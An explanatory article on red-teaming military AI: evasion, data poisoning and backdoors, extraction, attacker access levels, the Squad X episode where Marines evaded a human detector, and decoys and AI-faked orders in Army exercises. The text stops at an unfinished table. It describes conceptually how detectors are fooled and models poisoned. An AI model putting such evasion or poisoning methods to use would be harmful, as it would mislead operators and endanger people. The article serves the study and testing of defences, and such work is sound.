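# Friendly-force red teaming of military AI in exercises and test programs

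## What it means for a military to attack its own AI

Friendly-force red teaming of military AI means attacking your own side's AI systems to find their weaknesses before an enemy does. Armed forces have long tested their bases and computer networks this way, and they now do the same to software that identifies people and vehicles in camera images, steers drones and ground vehicles, or answers questions in text. The attackers may be soldiers who try to slip past a detector, a unit that sets out decoys during an exercise, researchers who alter images in a laboratory, or a crowd of testers who probe a chatbot.

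Most of these systems use machine learning. To teach a program to recognize trucks, developers show it many examples and correct its errors until it labels trucks well. They call the resulting program a model. Nobody wrote the rule the model applies, and usually nobody can work it out afterwards, which is a large part of why these systems need a kind of testing that older software did not.

### Who attacks, and what they attack

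The usual definition of a red team comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). As DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, quotes it in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), a red team is a group authorized and organized to imitate a potential adversary's attacks on an organization's defenses. Its purpose is to improve those defenses by showing what a successful attack would do and what works against it. Without authorization, the same attack would be sabotage.

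In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the blue team is the group that defends against the mock attackers (the red team) over a significant period, in a representative operational setting, under rules that a neutral "white team" referees. For military AI, the blue team also includes the people who build and operate the system.

An opposing force is a unit that plays the enemy in a military exercise. Its main job is to give other units a hard fight to learn from, so it may expose a weakness in an AI system even when nobody planned to test that system. The Chinese military calls its opposing force the Blue Force, whereas the American military uses blue for the friendly side.

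The red team attacks the whole system under test: its sensors, data links, model and operators. Many researchers test only the model, which is easier. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that this misses the point of red teaming, because real attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI. The paper adds that individually secure components can combine into a vulnerable system, and that the right controls can keep a system secure even if some of its components are not. Laboratory tests of a model are therefore weak evidence of whether the system containing it is secure.

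### One detection, from scene to decision

For example, a small drone might watch a tree line for parked trucks. Its camera turns light from the scene, which includes a truck, leaves and a low sun, into a grid of numbers, and a data link carries the grid to a computer. A model on the computer returns a box around part of the image, a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.62". Software raises an alert if the score is above a threshold that somebody chose beforehand, say 0.50. An operator accepts or dismisses the alert, and then someone decides whether to send a patrol, fire, or do nothing.

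An opponent can interfere at every step. Changing the scene takes the least access. An opponent can put a net over a truck, place a dummy truck in the next field, or display a printed pattern known as an adversarial patch. An opponent can also use light or radio emissions to distort what the sensor records. A second sensor makes both kinds of attack harder, because a net that hides a truck from an ordinary camera may not hide its warm engine from a thermal one. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) for bidders on SABER, a program of field experiments with an AI red team, DARPA said that the attackers would have to consider effects on multiple sensors.

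An opponent can corrupt or interrupt the feed on the data link. An opponent can also tamper with the model, often long before the drone takes off. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing by the program's manager (Bastian, 2025), marks eight points of attack on an example battlefield system. Three of them are ways to poison the model: staging the environment so that bad examples enter the training data, breaking into the database that holds the data, and altering the model directly.

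The threshold makes the attack easier, because lowering the truck's score from 0.62 to 0.49 is enough to stop the alert. The score doesn't have to reach zero, and the operator never learns that it fell just short of the threshold.

An opponent can also exploit the system's operators. Some people consistently trust automated systems too much or too little, which testers call automation bias, and an opponent can take advantage of either error. A stream of false alerts, for example, may teach an operator to dismiss a true one. Ordinary deception also still works on the final decision. A commander who has seen a planted radio message may disbelieve a correct alert. DARPA planned to judge its red team partly by the decisions of a human "on the loop", who supervises the system and can step in. That seems the right thing to measure, since an attack on the model does little harm if the operator catches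 the resulting error.

### Misses, false alarms and precision

A detector can make two kinds of error. A missed detection, or false negative, is a real target that the system fails to report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of a target that isn't there. Precision is the share of reports that are correct. Recall, also called probability of detection, is the share of real targets that the system finds.

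Suppose a camera takes 1,000 images of a road, and 50 of them show one person each. The detector finds 40 of the 50 people, so its recall is 80 percent. It also raises 20 false alarms, so 40 of its 60 alarms are right and its precision is 67 percent. An opponent could then act in one of two ways. The people could disguise themselves, so that the detector finds only 10 of the 50. Or they could do nothing special while someone places dummies in 40 of the empty scenes, and the detector reports every dummy.

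| Invented example | Missed detections | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 10 | 20 | 80% | 67% | 97% |
| People disguise themselves | 40 | 20 | 20% | 33% | 94% |
| Opponent adds dummies | 10 | 60 | 80% | 40% | 93% |

Accuracy, the share of all images that the detector gets right, barely changes. Most of the images are empty and the detector still gets those right, so a fall in recall from 80 to 20 percent lowers accuracy by only three points. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 95 percent, better than this one under either attack. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same point with a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack" and is almost perfectly accurate but useless. Any report that gives only accuracy for a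 detector under attack deserves suspicion.

Lowering the detection threshold helps the blue team find some of the disguised people but causes more false alarms, while raising it rejects some dummies at the risk of missing real people. The guidebook describes an imaginary chemical-agent detector whose maker is rewarded for catching attacks. The maker therefore penalizes misses heavily in training, and the resulting false alarms could make the device unusable. An opponent can exploit the same trade-off by mixing disguises with decoys, because adjusting the threshold to counter one makes the other more effective.

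### Why a good test score can mislead

Developers usually collect one body of data and split it. They might train a model on 8,000 images and hold back 2,000 for the final test. Testing on the held-back images helps reveal whether the model has just memorized its training data. But those images come from the same cameras and seasons and show the same people walking in the same way, so the score mostly measures how well the model does on images like the ones it trained on.

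A person trying to get past a human detector has good reason to look or move unlike the people in its training data. If everyone in the data walks upright, the model may not recognize someone crawling under a tarpaulin as a person. Eight US Marines beat a DARPA-trained detector in roughly this way. The method requires no mathematics or knowledge of the model's internals, only a guess about what the training data left out.

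Many models are also brittle, meaning that a very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output, even for a scene well inside the range of the training data. Conventional test planning is poorly suited to finding such failures because testers measure performance at selected conditions and assume that it changes smoothly in between. That assumption is mostly safe for aircraft, and testers can use physics to predict where it fails, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense notes that no such theory exists for most machine learning, and that unacceptable results can be scattered throughout the range of conditions instead of appearing at its edges. It concludes that average and worst-case performance will typically need to be measured separately, and that finding the worst case requires red-teaming techniques that search between the planned test points.

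Retraining on the failures helps with those failures, but the opponent can look for new ones. The guidebook lists adversary responses among the causes of "drift", the decline in a model's performance as real conditions diverge from its data. There is also no general fix for brittleness in sight. Sinha and colleagues observed in 2025 that after more than a decade of studying altered images that fool classifiers, researchers had made little progress on robustness. A military model's test score is therefore best read as a measure of how it performed on the test date under the stated conditions.

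### Three kinds of attack and four levels of access

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalog of attacks on AI, sorts attacks partly by when they happen and what the attacker wants. Three kinds matter most for military perception systems.

Evasion happens after training, when the model is in use. The attacker changes what the model senses so that its output is wrong. Vassilev and colleagues mostly mean small computed changes that people may not notice. In military testing, it makes sense for the word to also cover physical objects such as a net or a dummy.

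Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples or tampers with the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. In a backdoor attack, which is one kind of poisoning, the attacker trains the model to respond to a chosen pattern and later presents that pattern in the field. Poisoning is hard to test for because the damage can stay hidden. In the call for proposals for its field experiments, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA gives the example of poisoned data that degrade a vehicle's vision in one environment while the vehicle still performs well on test ranges.

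In an extraction attack, the attacker steals the model's parameters or design, either by querying it repeatedly or by breaking into the computer that holds it. Extraction does not change the model's outputs by itself, but an attacker with a copy can practice evasion attacks on it in private.

How hard any of these attacks is depends on the attacker's access level, and so does the meaning of a successful test.

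In a white-box test, the attacker knows the system's training data, design and parameters and, in the most demanding version, its defenses. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate which changes to an image lower the score fastest. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason for such tests is to probe a system against the worst possible adversary. RAND, the research organization, likewise treats white-box attacks delivered digitally as the best case for the attacker. A successful white-box attack proves that a weakness exists but gives little idea of whether an enemy could find or use it.

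Gray-box attackers know some things about the model, such as its design but not its parameters. Black-box attackers know almost nothing about the model's internals, but they can often submit inputs, observe the outputs and adjust. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary users. That reasoning fits a commercial web service better than a targeting system, whose operators do not let the enemy submit images.

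The fourth level is "hidden-box" access. DARPA said in its FAQ that the SABER tests would include it, in answer to a bidder who had asked about "no box" access, but did not define the term. Two academic papers describe something similar. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a no-box attacker as one who cannot see the model's training data or outputs and has only a few samples that the model would probably label correctly. The number is limited because an attacker with enough samples could train a close imitation of the target. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, describes an attacker who cannot query the model before the real attempt, and rates this as the most challenging setting because there is no feedback to learn from. Soldiers who try a disguise on a detector whose output they have never seen are in roughly this position.

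An enemy's level of access to a model can change. *SoK* considers an attacker who holds the hardware with the model locked inside it and can query the model without limit, which is roughly the position of an army that has captured an intact drone. A blue team that tests only against hidden-box attackers is assuming that no drone will be captured.

### Official testing, and testing against an opponent

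Armed forces test systems in two ways. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its design requirements. Under the Pentagon's guidance, it is meant to characterize performance and risk and to inform the engineers and the officials who manage the purchase. Operational testing checks whether typical users can do the mission with the system. *Title 10 US Code*, the body of law on the US armed forces, defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of equipment for use by typical military users, and the evaluation of the results. For the truck-spotting drone, a developmental test might measure recall at set distances and light levels with engineers at the controls. An operational test would give the drone to an infantry company and ask the soldiers to find trucks with it.

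Either kind of test can be run with or without someone trying to defeat the system. Without an opponent, it is essentially a reliability test, which treats failures as events that occur at some rate. Suppose the drone misses trucks whenever the sun is directly behind them, which happens in 1 percent of sightings. The reliability test records a 1 percent miss rate, and most programs would accept that. But an opponent who notices the flaw can choose the conditions, and will park the trucks with the sun behind them whenever possible. The same flaw then makes the drone miss them for as much of the day as the sun's position allows.

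An opponent who adapts is a harder test than one who works through a fixed list of attacks. Adaptation can mean changing the attack after seeing how the last one went. Vassilev and colleagues use the term to mean designing an attack around a known defense. For SABER, DARPA planned to let the red team learn from each assessment, but without back-and-forth with the blue team.

### Five questions for reading a study

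*Red-Teaming for Generative AI (2024)* proposes a long list of questions for people planning red-team exercises, including what threat they have in mind, what access testers will get, what counts as success and who will see the reports. A shorter list covers most of what a reader of results on military AI needs to ask.

- Was there a baseline? A detector that finds 20 percent of disguised people has lost three quarters of its power if it normally finds 80 percent, and almost nothing if it normally finds 25. Without the system's measured performance when nobody is attacking, nobody can tell how much of a failure to credit to the attack.

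- Did the attacker adapt? If a system survives ten tricks chosen in advance, that is mild good news. Surviving a team that had a week to study its own failures would be much better evidence. The access level belongs under this question too, since it limits what the attacker can learn.

- Was the setting realistic? In its call for proposals DARPA treats earlier research as an upper bound on what attacks can do, because researchers usually had direct control of the model's inputs and full access to its parameters. In the field, lighting, weather, distance and viewing angle keep changing. Whether attacks come near the upper bound there was, in DARPA's words, "still an open question" in March 2025.

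- Did anyone measure the result? An anecdote can establish that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Even a clean sweep can say less than it seems to: against a detector that catches one intruder in four, ten intruders in a row would still get through about one time in eighteen by luck alone, if each attempt is independent.

- Who published it? A program office has reasons to report success, a red team has reasons to report damage, and a retold story tends to lose its inconvenient details. Secrecy filters the record as well. DARPA told SABER bidders that any publication would need its approval first and that the program was classified at the Secret level, so a lack of published failures is poor evidence that a fielded system has none.

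## Eight Marines against a DARPA-trained human detector

The best-known case of troops beating a military AI system comes from Squad X, a DARPA program that gave infantry squads robots, drones and new sensors. Engineers were building a detector to warn a squad of approaching people. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, Phil Root, the program's manager, set up a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected.

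Eight Marines tried to approach a robot in the middle of a traffic circle without being detected. Two somersaulted toward it for 300 meters. Two others hid under a cardboard box and could be heard giggling the whole time. Another stripped a fir tree and walked in behind the branches, grinning. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes Root as saying, "Eight Marines — not a single one got detected."

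Five of the eight Marines used those methods. The usual accounts leave out what the other three did, and the standard explanation of the failure depends on that omission.

### One witness, many retellings

Root told the story to Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official who works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Scharre (2023) published it in *Four Battlegrounds*, a book about the international contest over AI. The book came out on February 28, but the story had spread in January, after Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, posted excerpts on Twitter. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* was based on an excerpt and identified the narrator only as "Phil". The retellings all rest on Root's account, and he was apparently there, since he describes hearing the giggling.

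The retellings disagree on details. Task & Purpose used "security camera" in its headline, although Root talks about a robot in the same article. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) refers to cameras throughout and names the US Army as the tester, perhaps because Root was an Army officer. *The AI battlefield* (2023), a profile of Scharre by his old university, WashU, describes an "AI sensor" that trained for a week and somersaults that covered 300 yards. Root's own word, "robot", seems the safest term for the device.

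PetaPixel credits Root with the explanation that the AI had learned to detect people walking, but Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) attributes the same words to Scharre. If the attribution to Scharre is right, the usual explanation comes from the author of the book and may never have been the engineers' finding.

A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the story appeared to refer to an early prototype test in Squad X Core Technologies, an earlier program that developed technology for Squad X. The spokesperson added that in the next experiment the team showed a detection ability that "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". DARPA had not read the book. The agency acknowledged a test of this kind and did not dispute the result, but it gave no date, scores or description of the harder environment.

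Other documents narrow the date. In December 2015, DARPA (2015) still described Core Technologies by what it aimed to develop. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017), a budget document, lists live experiments with individual technologies among the plans for fiscal year 2017. By November 2018, when DARPA published *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018), Marine squads had tried whole systems. The game at the traffic circle therefore probably took place between 2016 and 2018, though none of these documents mentions it.

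Root was probably speaking from memory. Task & Purpose calls him deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, a job he started in June 2019, according to his DARPA staff profile, *Philip Root*. If he held that title when he spoke to Scharre, he was recalling the test months or years later.

### Why the detector missed them

Scharre calls the failure distributional shift, because the detector had trained on people walking and then had to interpret something else. Root had told him that people are hard to recognize because a walking person looks different from a standing one, and a person carrying a weapon looks different again, whereas a tank still looks like a tank when it moves.

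The model had learned to recognize the Marines as they looked while walking, rather than humans in general. Training rewards whatever visual cues separate the people in the images from the background. Nobody has published which cues this model relied on, but they probably included a tall, narrow outline, a head above shoulders and a pair of swinging legs. Nearly every walking Marine shows these cues, so another six days of walking would not have exposed the problem. A somersaulting Marine shows few of them for most of each roll.

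The somersaults and the box call for different fixes. The somersaulting Marines were in plain view, so adding pictures of people rolling, crawling and crouching to the training data might well have fixed that failure. The box left little of the Marines visible. Engineers could train the model to flag boxes, but ordinary rubbish would then cause false alarms, and Marines could hide in something else, such as a barrel. To catch the Marines inside, the software would have to infer that a box moving steadily toward a robot probably has somebody in it. The fir tree is an intermediate case, because the Marine's smile showed through the branches.

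A sentry would have had little trouble spotting the Marines. He or she could have heard giggling from the box and seen the fir tree cross the traffic circle, and two men tumbling for 300 meters are more conspicuous than two men walking. Part of the sentry's advantage is that people can hear and can follow a scene over time. If the detector judged each image separately, it could not have registered that the tree was moving, however varied its training data. None of the accounts specifies whether it worked this way.

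The accounts also allow two other explanations. The detector may just have been poor. If any of the three unaccounted-for Marines walked up to the robot normally, it failed at the task it had trained for, and the somersaults were irrelevant. The location may also have hurt its performance. According to WashU, the sensor was in an exposed spot on the day of the test, and if the training took place somewhere else, the model faced a new background as well as new behavior. Having a few Marines walk normally toward the robot that day would have checked both possibilities, but no account mentions such a control.

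### How strong an opponent the Marines were

The Marines beat the detector in a day using a box and a tree, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they had any training in attacking machine learning. The case is most useful for showing that an opponent with almost no resources can find a gap that the engineers missed.

The Marines had spent six days providing the detector's training data, so they knew very well what it had been trained on, which an enemy usually would not. That gave them much more information than black-box access would, even if they knew nothing about the model's design. It is also unclear whether they went one after another, which would have let the later ones copy what had worked.

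The game was also easier than combat because the Marines had to get past only a machine. Alert riflemen would see someone somersaulting toward them for 300 meters. Under Squad X, the detector was meant to work alongside a squad, so a test of the whole system would have included the squad's members. But they could back up the detector only if the squad pointed the robot somewhere they were also watching. Scharre told Task & Purpose that DARPA wanted to sense people approaching the squad in complex urban environments. A sensor is most valuable on the side where nobody is looking, but no one would be there to catch what it missed.

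### What eight misses can prove

Suppose the detector had a fixed probability p of catching a Marine who used tricks like these, and that the eight attempts were independent. The chance of eight misses in a row is then (1 − p)^8. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

The result is consistent with a detector that catches anywhere from none to about 31 percent of such intruders. That rules out a good detector, at least against this mix of tricks.

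Eight is probably too high a count of the attempts. The two Marines under one box made a single attempt, and the two somersaulters seem to have gone together. Counting each pair once leaves six attempts and raises the bound to 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39 percent. Even those six were hardly independent, since they shared the same model, place and day. If the sun was shining into the camera, for example, it may have impaired detection in every attempt. In the extreme case, where a single shared cause decided every outcome, there is only one observation and the bound is 95 percent, which rules out very little.

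At least for the Marines who somersaulted, a consistent blind spot explains the detector's failure better than bad luck does. Somersaulting 300 meters takes minutes, and a camera taking even two pictures a second would have captured hundreds of images in that time. A detector that failed only occasionally would probably have raised an alarm on at least one of them.

It is harder to tell whether the tricks caused the blind spot without a baseline. For three invented baselines, the table shows the probability that every attempt would have succeeded if the tricks made no difference.

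| Share of ordinary walkers the detector catches | Chance that all 8 attempts succeed | Chance that all 6 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 6 |
| 50% | 1 in 256 | 1 in 64 |
| 80% | 1 in 390,625 | 1 in 15,625 |

Root presumably believed that the detector worked on walking people before he staged the contest, so the bottom rows seem more likely than the top one. But that is a guess about his reasons, and nobody has published a figure. The 2017 budget document lists a completed "Squad X Baseline" experiment, but in it DARPA measured how an Army rifle squad performed with its existing equipment, not how well the detector worked.

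The false-alarm rate, repeat trials with other Marines, and a retest of the same tricks on a retrained model are also missing. The "next experiment" that the spokesperson mentioned might have filled some of these gaps, but DARPA did not tell Business Insider whether anyone in it tried to hide. Selection bias is also a problem, because Root and the newspapers would have had little reason to tell the story of a squad that played the same game and was detected.

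### What Squad X reported from the field

DARPA intended Squad X to give soldiers on foot some of the capabilities that vehicle crews already had. The program's web page, *Squad X*, lists four areas of work: precision weapons, disruption of enemy communications and drones, sensing, and autonomy. Automatic threat detection was part of sensing. DARPA's 2017 budget document and its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) together show annual budgets of between $28 million and $39 million for fiscal years 2016 to 2019.

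The main field tests took place at the Marine Corps training center in Twentynine Palms, California. After the first, in 2018, Root said a squad using the robots and drones could complete a mission that normally takes a platoon. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes the next round, in early 2019. Squads in sensor-fitted vests moved through desert and mock city blocks while Lockheed Martin's ground robots and drones scouted ahead and watched the flanks. The machines carried cameras, ground radar and electronic surveillance tools, some live and some simulated, and sent their findings to the Marines' handheld devices. A second system, from the contractor CACI, located radio signals.

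Root reported a "steady evolution of tactics", and users asked for controls that they could learn in an hour or less. DARPA published no detection or false-alarm rates from the 2019 test and did not mention anyone trying to fool the sensors. The announcement is evidence that Marines could work with the equipment, but it contains no information on whether the equipment would have detected the eight Marines at the traffic circle.

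Root's later descriptions suggest that detection had become more sophisticated. He told Stone, in *Knock, knock. Who's there?*, that the team had trained ground robots to recognize doors and windows and give them priority, so that the system could find people as soon as they came out. The robots also combined infrared, motion and still images, and showed the operator each piece of evidence. Such a system might have done better against the Marines, because a moving box registers as motion even when no person is visible. But an opponent who learned that the robot prioritized doorways could come from somewhere else.

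Another Squad X experiment came closer to a proper test of hiding. Drones carrying AI tried to identify Marines in several environments and several kinds of camouflage, and in some cases the uniforms worked, according to AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, which gives no rates. Root thought the government should own the data and provide it to contractors, since each company would otherwise have to find the same uniforms and terrain. Sharing data is a sensible remedy for a detector trained only on walking people, but it covers only the behavior that somebody thinks to record.

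As the program ended, a Marine unit based in Okinawa was taking CACI's radios to sea, C4ISRNET reported in *31st MEU tests artificial intelligence sensing gear*. Root told AFCEA that the radios were technically not AI because they did not use machine learning. Lockheed's system, which did the visual scouting, was still a testbed, and he did not expect to see it in combat any time soon.

The Marines beat an early prototype, and if the dating above is right, their test was at least about eight years old by the end of 2026. Scharre told Task & Purpose in 2023 that the result did not indicate what AI could do at that point. A current detector, trained on far more varied pictures, may well recognize a somersaulting man, but only a new test can show whether it would also catch two Marines in a box.

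## Decoys and false signals at US Army training centers

The Army's combat training centers stage much larger contests of deception than the Marines' one-day game against a prototype at the traffic circle. A visiting brigade of several thousand soldiers fights for two weeks against a resident unit that plays the enemy full time. Since 2024, officers have described several battles there in which cheap decoys drew artillery fire. Their accounts are useful evidence about deceiving an opponent who has drones and radio sensors, but poor evidence about AI, because the decoys had to fool people and nobody has reported that a model made any of the mistakes.

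### How a rotation works

The Army has four of these centers: the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California; the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana (Fort Johnson in 2024); the Joint Multinational Readiness Center at Hohenfels, Germany; and a Pacific center split between Hawaii and Alaska. During a 14-day "rotation", a visiting brigade must seize and defend objectives against the center's own opposing force (White, 2026, *How the Army's training 'crucible' bases are changing*).

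The opposing forces are regular Army units. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, nicknamed Blackhorse, plays the enemy at Fort Irwin. The 1st Battalion, 509th Infantry, known as Geronimo, does so in Louisiana, and the 1st Battalion, 4th Infantry, does so at Hohenfels. These units know the ground and get far more practice than visiting units. One Blackhorse captain has averaged eight to ten simulated battles a year for seven years.

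The two sides do not fire live ammunition at each other. Under the National Training Center's *Exercise Operating Procedures* (2023), soldiers and vehicles carry laser equipment that scores hits from direct-fire weapons, such as rifles and tank guns. A laser can't imitate a shell that arcs over a hill, so the center has separate procedures for artillery, including tables for assessing damage by hand. When a colonel says his brigade destroyed the enemy's artillery, he means the exercise counted the guns as destroyed.

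Soldiers called observer coach/trainers act as referees, with at least one in every company-sized unit. They rule on engagements, watch the planning and coach the visiting troops. They also prepare review slides for the unit to take home. The slides are not meant for the public, so reporters have relied mostly on interviews with commanders.

### Louisiana, August 2024: Geronimo shoots at signals

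The 2nd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division flew 500 miles from Kentucky to Louisiana with about 250 homemade decoys. Each used a $30 Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, to broadcast the names of devices that a headquarters might contain. Defense News gives "command post laptop" and "Garmin smartwatch" as examples. The brigade took the idea partly from Geronimo, according to DefenseScoop's *Cheap electronic decoys providing Army units more flexibility and options on battlefield* (2024).

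Captain Charlie O'Hagan, who commanded the brigade's reconnaissance company, described the plan in Task & Purpose's *‘Trade steel for blood’*. Soldiers scattered fake battalion and company headquarters across the southern part of the training area. On the first two nights, a battalion there switched on its decoys to suggest a force moving from west to east. The real battalion kept its transmitters off, so Geronimo's sensors picked up signs of two battalions where only one was maneuvering.

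Geronimo fired on the signals without sending anyone to look. "The enemy spent 50% of their artillery against the dirt," Colonel James Stultz, the brigade's commander, told reporters. The firing also revealed roughly where Geronimo's guns were, so the brigade could aim at them.

The 50 percent figure refers to one fight, not the whole rotation, and nobody has published the number of rounds. The reports disagree about the details. Defense News places the trick in one of the first fights, while DefenseScoop's *Army puts its ‘transforming in contact’ concept to biggest test yet* describes an area defense with around 50 decoys. In Breaking Defense's *Army using ‘transformation in contact’ to make case for new weapons*, the division's commander, Major General Brett Sylvia, refers to "a couple dozen" clusters. If 50 is right, the circuit boards cost about $1,500 in total. O'Hagan said the plan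 hid one battalion "for some time", and nobody has published a more precise figure for how long it went undetected.

Measures other than the decoys may also have helped the brigade. It had cut its command post from about 30 people to eight and moved the antennas up to two kilometers away, connecting them by fiber cable. Geronimo couldn't tell whether the small post belonged to a brigade or to a lower unit. Even so, one of Geronimo's drones found the brigade's mobile command post in the first week and followed it. The brigade's soldiers failed to lure the drone into a ring of counter-drone equipment, but they did evade it.

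The brigade brought an AI app called Shrike, which identified vehicles in drone footage, sometimes from a wheel or bumper sticking out of a camouflage net, and drafted fire missions for a human to approve. But the brigade was the side doing the deceiving, and none of these reports mentions Geronimo trying to fool Shrike.

### Hohenfels, January 2025: a signal and a howitzer

Five months later, the 3rd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division faced a more careful opposing force at Hohenfels, which would not fire on a radio signal until a scout or drone had confirmed that something was there, according to DefenseScoop's *Updated network gear allows US soldiers to be more dispersed*. The brigade had studied the Louisiana rotation and concluded that emitters alone would fail, since a scout would find an empty field, so it put inflatable copies of the M777 towed howitzer next to its emitters.

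Colonel Joshua Glonek, the brigade's commander, said that the first time, soldiers set out the inflatable guns and emitters at night, near the brigade's normal artillery positions. The opposing force detected the signal and sent scouts, who mistook the inflatables for real howitzers. Its artillery then fired at the decoys. The brigade had radars in position to detect the incoming rounds, and its own guns fired back and destroyed the opposing artillery. Glonek said all of this happened within six hours.

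Glonek said in an interview reported in TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* that the opposing force fired at the decoys on three occasions during the rotation. He did not say how many times the brigade set decoys out, so this could be three successes in three attempts, which would be remarkable, or three in thirty, which would mean that the opposing force usually ignored the decoys or saw through them.

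The opposing force fell for the fake howitzers even though its scouts were competent enough to find real soldiers by sight. Major Mark Matthey, the force's executive officer, said that his unit picked up few of the brigade's signals but could see from the air how the brigade had spread out. Its reconnaissance also found the brigade's companies and platoons, which had stayed too close together.

Cold weather may have helped the inflatable decoys by shortening drone flights, leaving less time to recognize a howitzer as fake. DefenseScoop's *Army ‘transforming-in-contact’ unit using more drones than ever before* reports that drones that flew for 20 minutes in Louisiana managed only four or five in Germany. Those figures are for the visiting brigades' drones, but the cold presumably affected the opposing force's batteries too.

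### A decoy has to pass every check

The two rotations suggest that a decoy must pass every check the enemy makes before firing. Suppose an emitter fools the radio sensors nine times in ten. If the enemy fires on signals alone, 90 percent of these decoys draw fire. If the enemy also sends a scout, who finds bare ground, almost none do. Adding an inflatable howitzer that fools two scouts in three raises the figure to 60 percent (0.9 × 2/3).

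That arithmetic is right only if the checks are independent, and they probably aren't. A scout who goes to confirm a battery expects to see one, so an inflatable can fool him more easily than it could fool someone who comes across it by chance. A second check therefore protects the enemy less than it seems to, unless the person making it doesn't know the result of the first.

A third brigade used a more elaborate decoy at Fort Irwin in 2024. The 1st Armored Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division recorded its command posts' emissions and replayed them where it expected Blackhorse to look. Blackhorse attacked the fake post and exposed its own position. Colonel Jim Armstrong, the brigade's commander, said that enemy fire or contact never forced him to move his real command post. In DefenseScoop's *Army unit to mature electromagnetic deception tools*, a division spokesperson said that the decoy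 had both physical and electronic components, and that the unit wanted it to imitate as many of the nine forms of contact in Army doctrine as possible.

Captain Paul Dolan, who trains battalion intelligence staffs at Fort Irwin, writes in *Like Moths to a False Flame* (2025) that a decoy command post has to match the real one's radio emissions, heat, and visible equipment such as tents and antennas. Heat matters because good thermal cameras are now widely available. The real command post has to hide the same signatures, or the enemy will find both. CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* reaches a similar conclusion from the Second World War and the Gulf War, in which deception worked best when it combined physical displays, signals and behavior.

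Dolan also describes preventing the enemy from checking a decoy. If a brigade shoots down the drones that come to inspect its decoy, the enemy may take the protection as proof that the target is real and fire without looking. He offers this as doctrine and reports no trial of it. His proposed measure of success is more generally useful. He would judge a deception by what the enemy does, so an inflatable howitzer that looks convincing to its own side but draws no fire has failed.

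### How Blackhorse finds and misleads its visitors

Blackhorse has only about 40 percent of an armored brigade's combat power, so it depends on finding the visitors' headquarters and striking them early. Its ground sensors pick up emissions from satellite-linked computers and FM radios. When they detect something, Blackhorse sends a drone, usually a large MQ-1C Gray Eagle, which stays just long enough to confirm the target. A targeting cell then passes the location to the artillery. The steps are much the same as at Hohenfels, and Dolan traces them to Russian and Chinese doctrine, which Blackhorse imitates.

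Colonel Kevin Black, the regiment's commander, and four other officers wrote about this system for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. After six months of debate in the fall and winter of 2024–2025, they reorganized the regiment and created Centaur Squadron, which uses scouts, drones and electronic warfare teams to keep contact with a brigade out to about 15 kilometers. They found that more sensors had made the battlefield easier to observe but not easier to interpret, partly because of deception. They wrote that interpretation takes large amounts of "human and machine analytical power", but did not name any software or say what it decides.

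Blackhorse also attacks the visitors' communications and tries to undermine their trust in those communications. Blackhorse officers described three methods in Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (February 2026).

- Jamming slows brigades down more than it silences them. Blackhorse can't completely shut down a visiting unit's communications, and one captain called a new satellite system for battalion headquarters and above particularly hard to jam. But the backups are staticky radio calls or basic text chat in place of a live digital map. Decisions take longer, subunits move without coordination, and Blackhorse picks them off one at a time.

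- Eavesdropping exploits careless drone operators. Blackhorse tunes in to their video feeds, which sometimes display the operators' own GPS coordinates, and launches a simulated strike on them.

- Generative AI produces false orders, memes and imitations of the visiting commanders' voices, which Blackhorse makes from online videos of speeches and ceremonies. "We've tested it successfully here," Black said.

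Black gave no figures for the AI-generated material. Success could mean that a company obeyed a fake order, or just that the voice sounded right. It is also unclear how often soldiers tried to authenticate an order by calling back on another channel, which would check a voice as a scout checks a radio signal.

Captain Jake Thomas, who heads the regiment's information warfare section, told Breaking Defense that his unit was seeing "an over-reliance on technology". The examples in the report are digital maps, networks and the habits officers build around them, rather than AI. Black recommends practicing on the backup systems all the time and letting junior leaders decide when to switch.

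### The mistakes were human

| Exercise | Who deceived whom | Who made the identification | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101st Airborne, Louisiana, 2024 | Visiting brigade deceived Geronimo | Soldiers with radio sensors | Half of Geronimo's artillery in one fight |
| 3rd Infantry Division, Fort Irwin, 2024 | Visiting brigade deceived Blackhorse | Probably analysts with radio sensors and drones | Attack on a fake command post |
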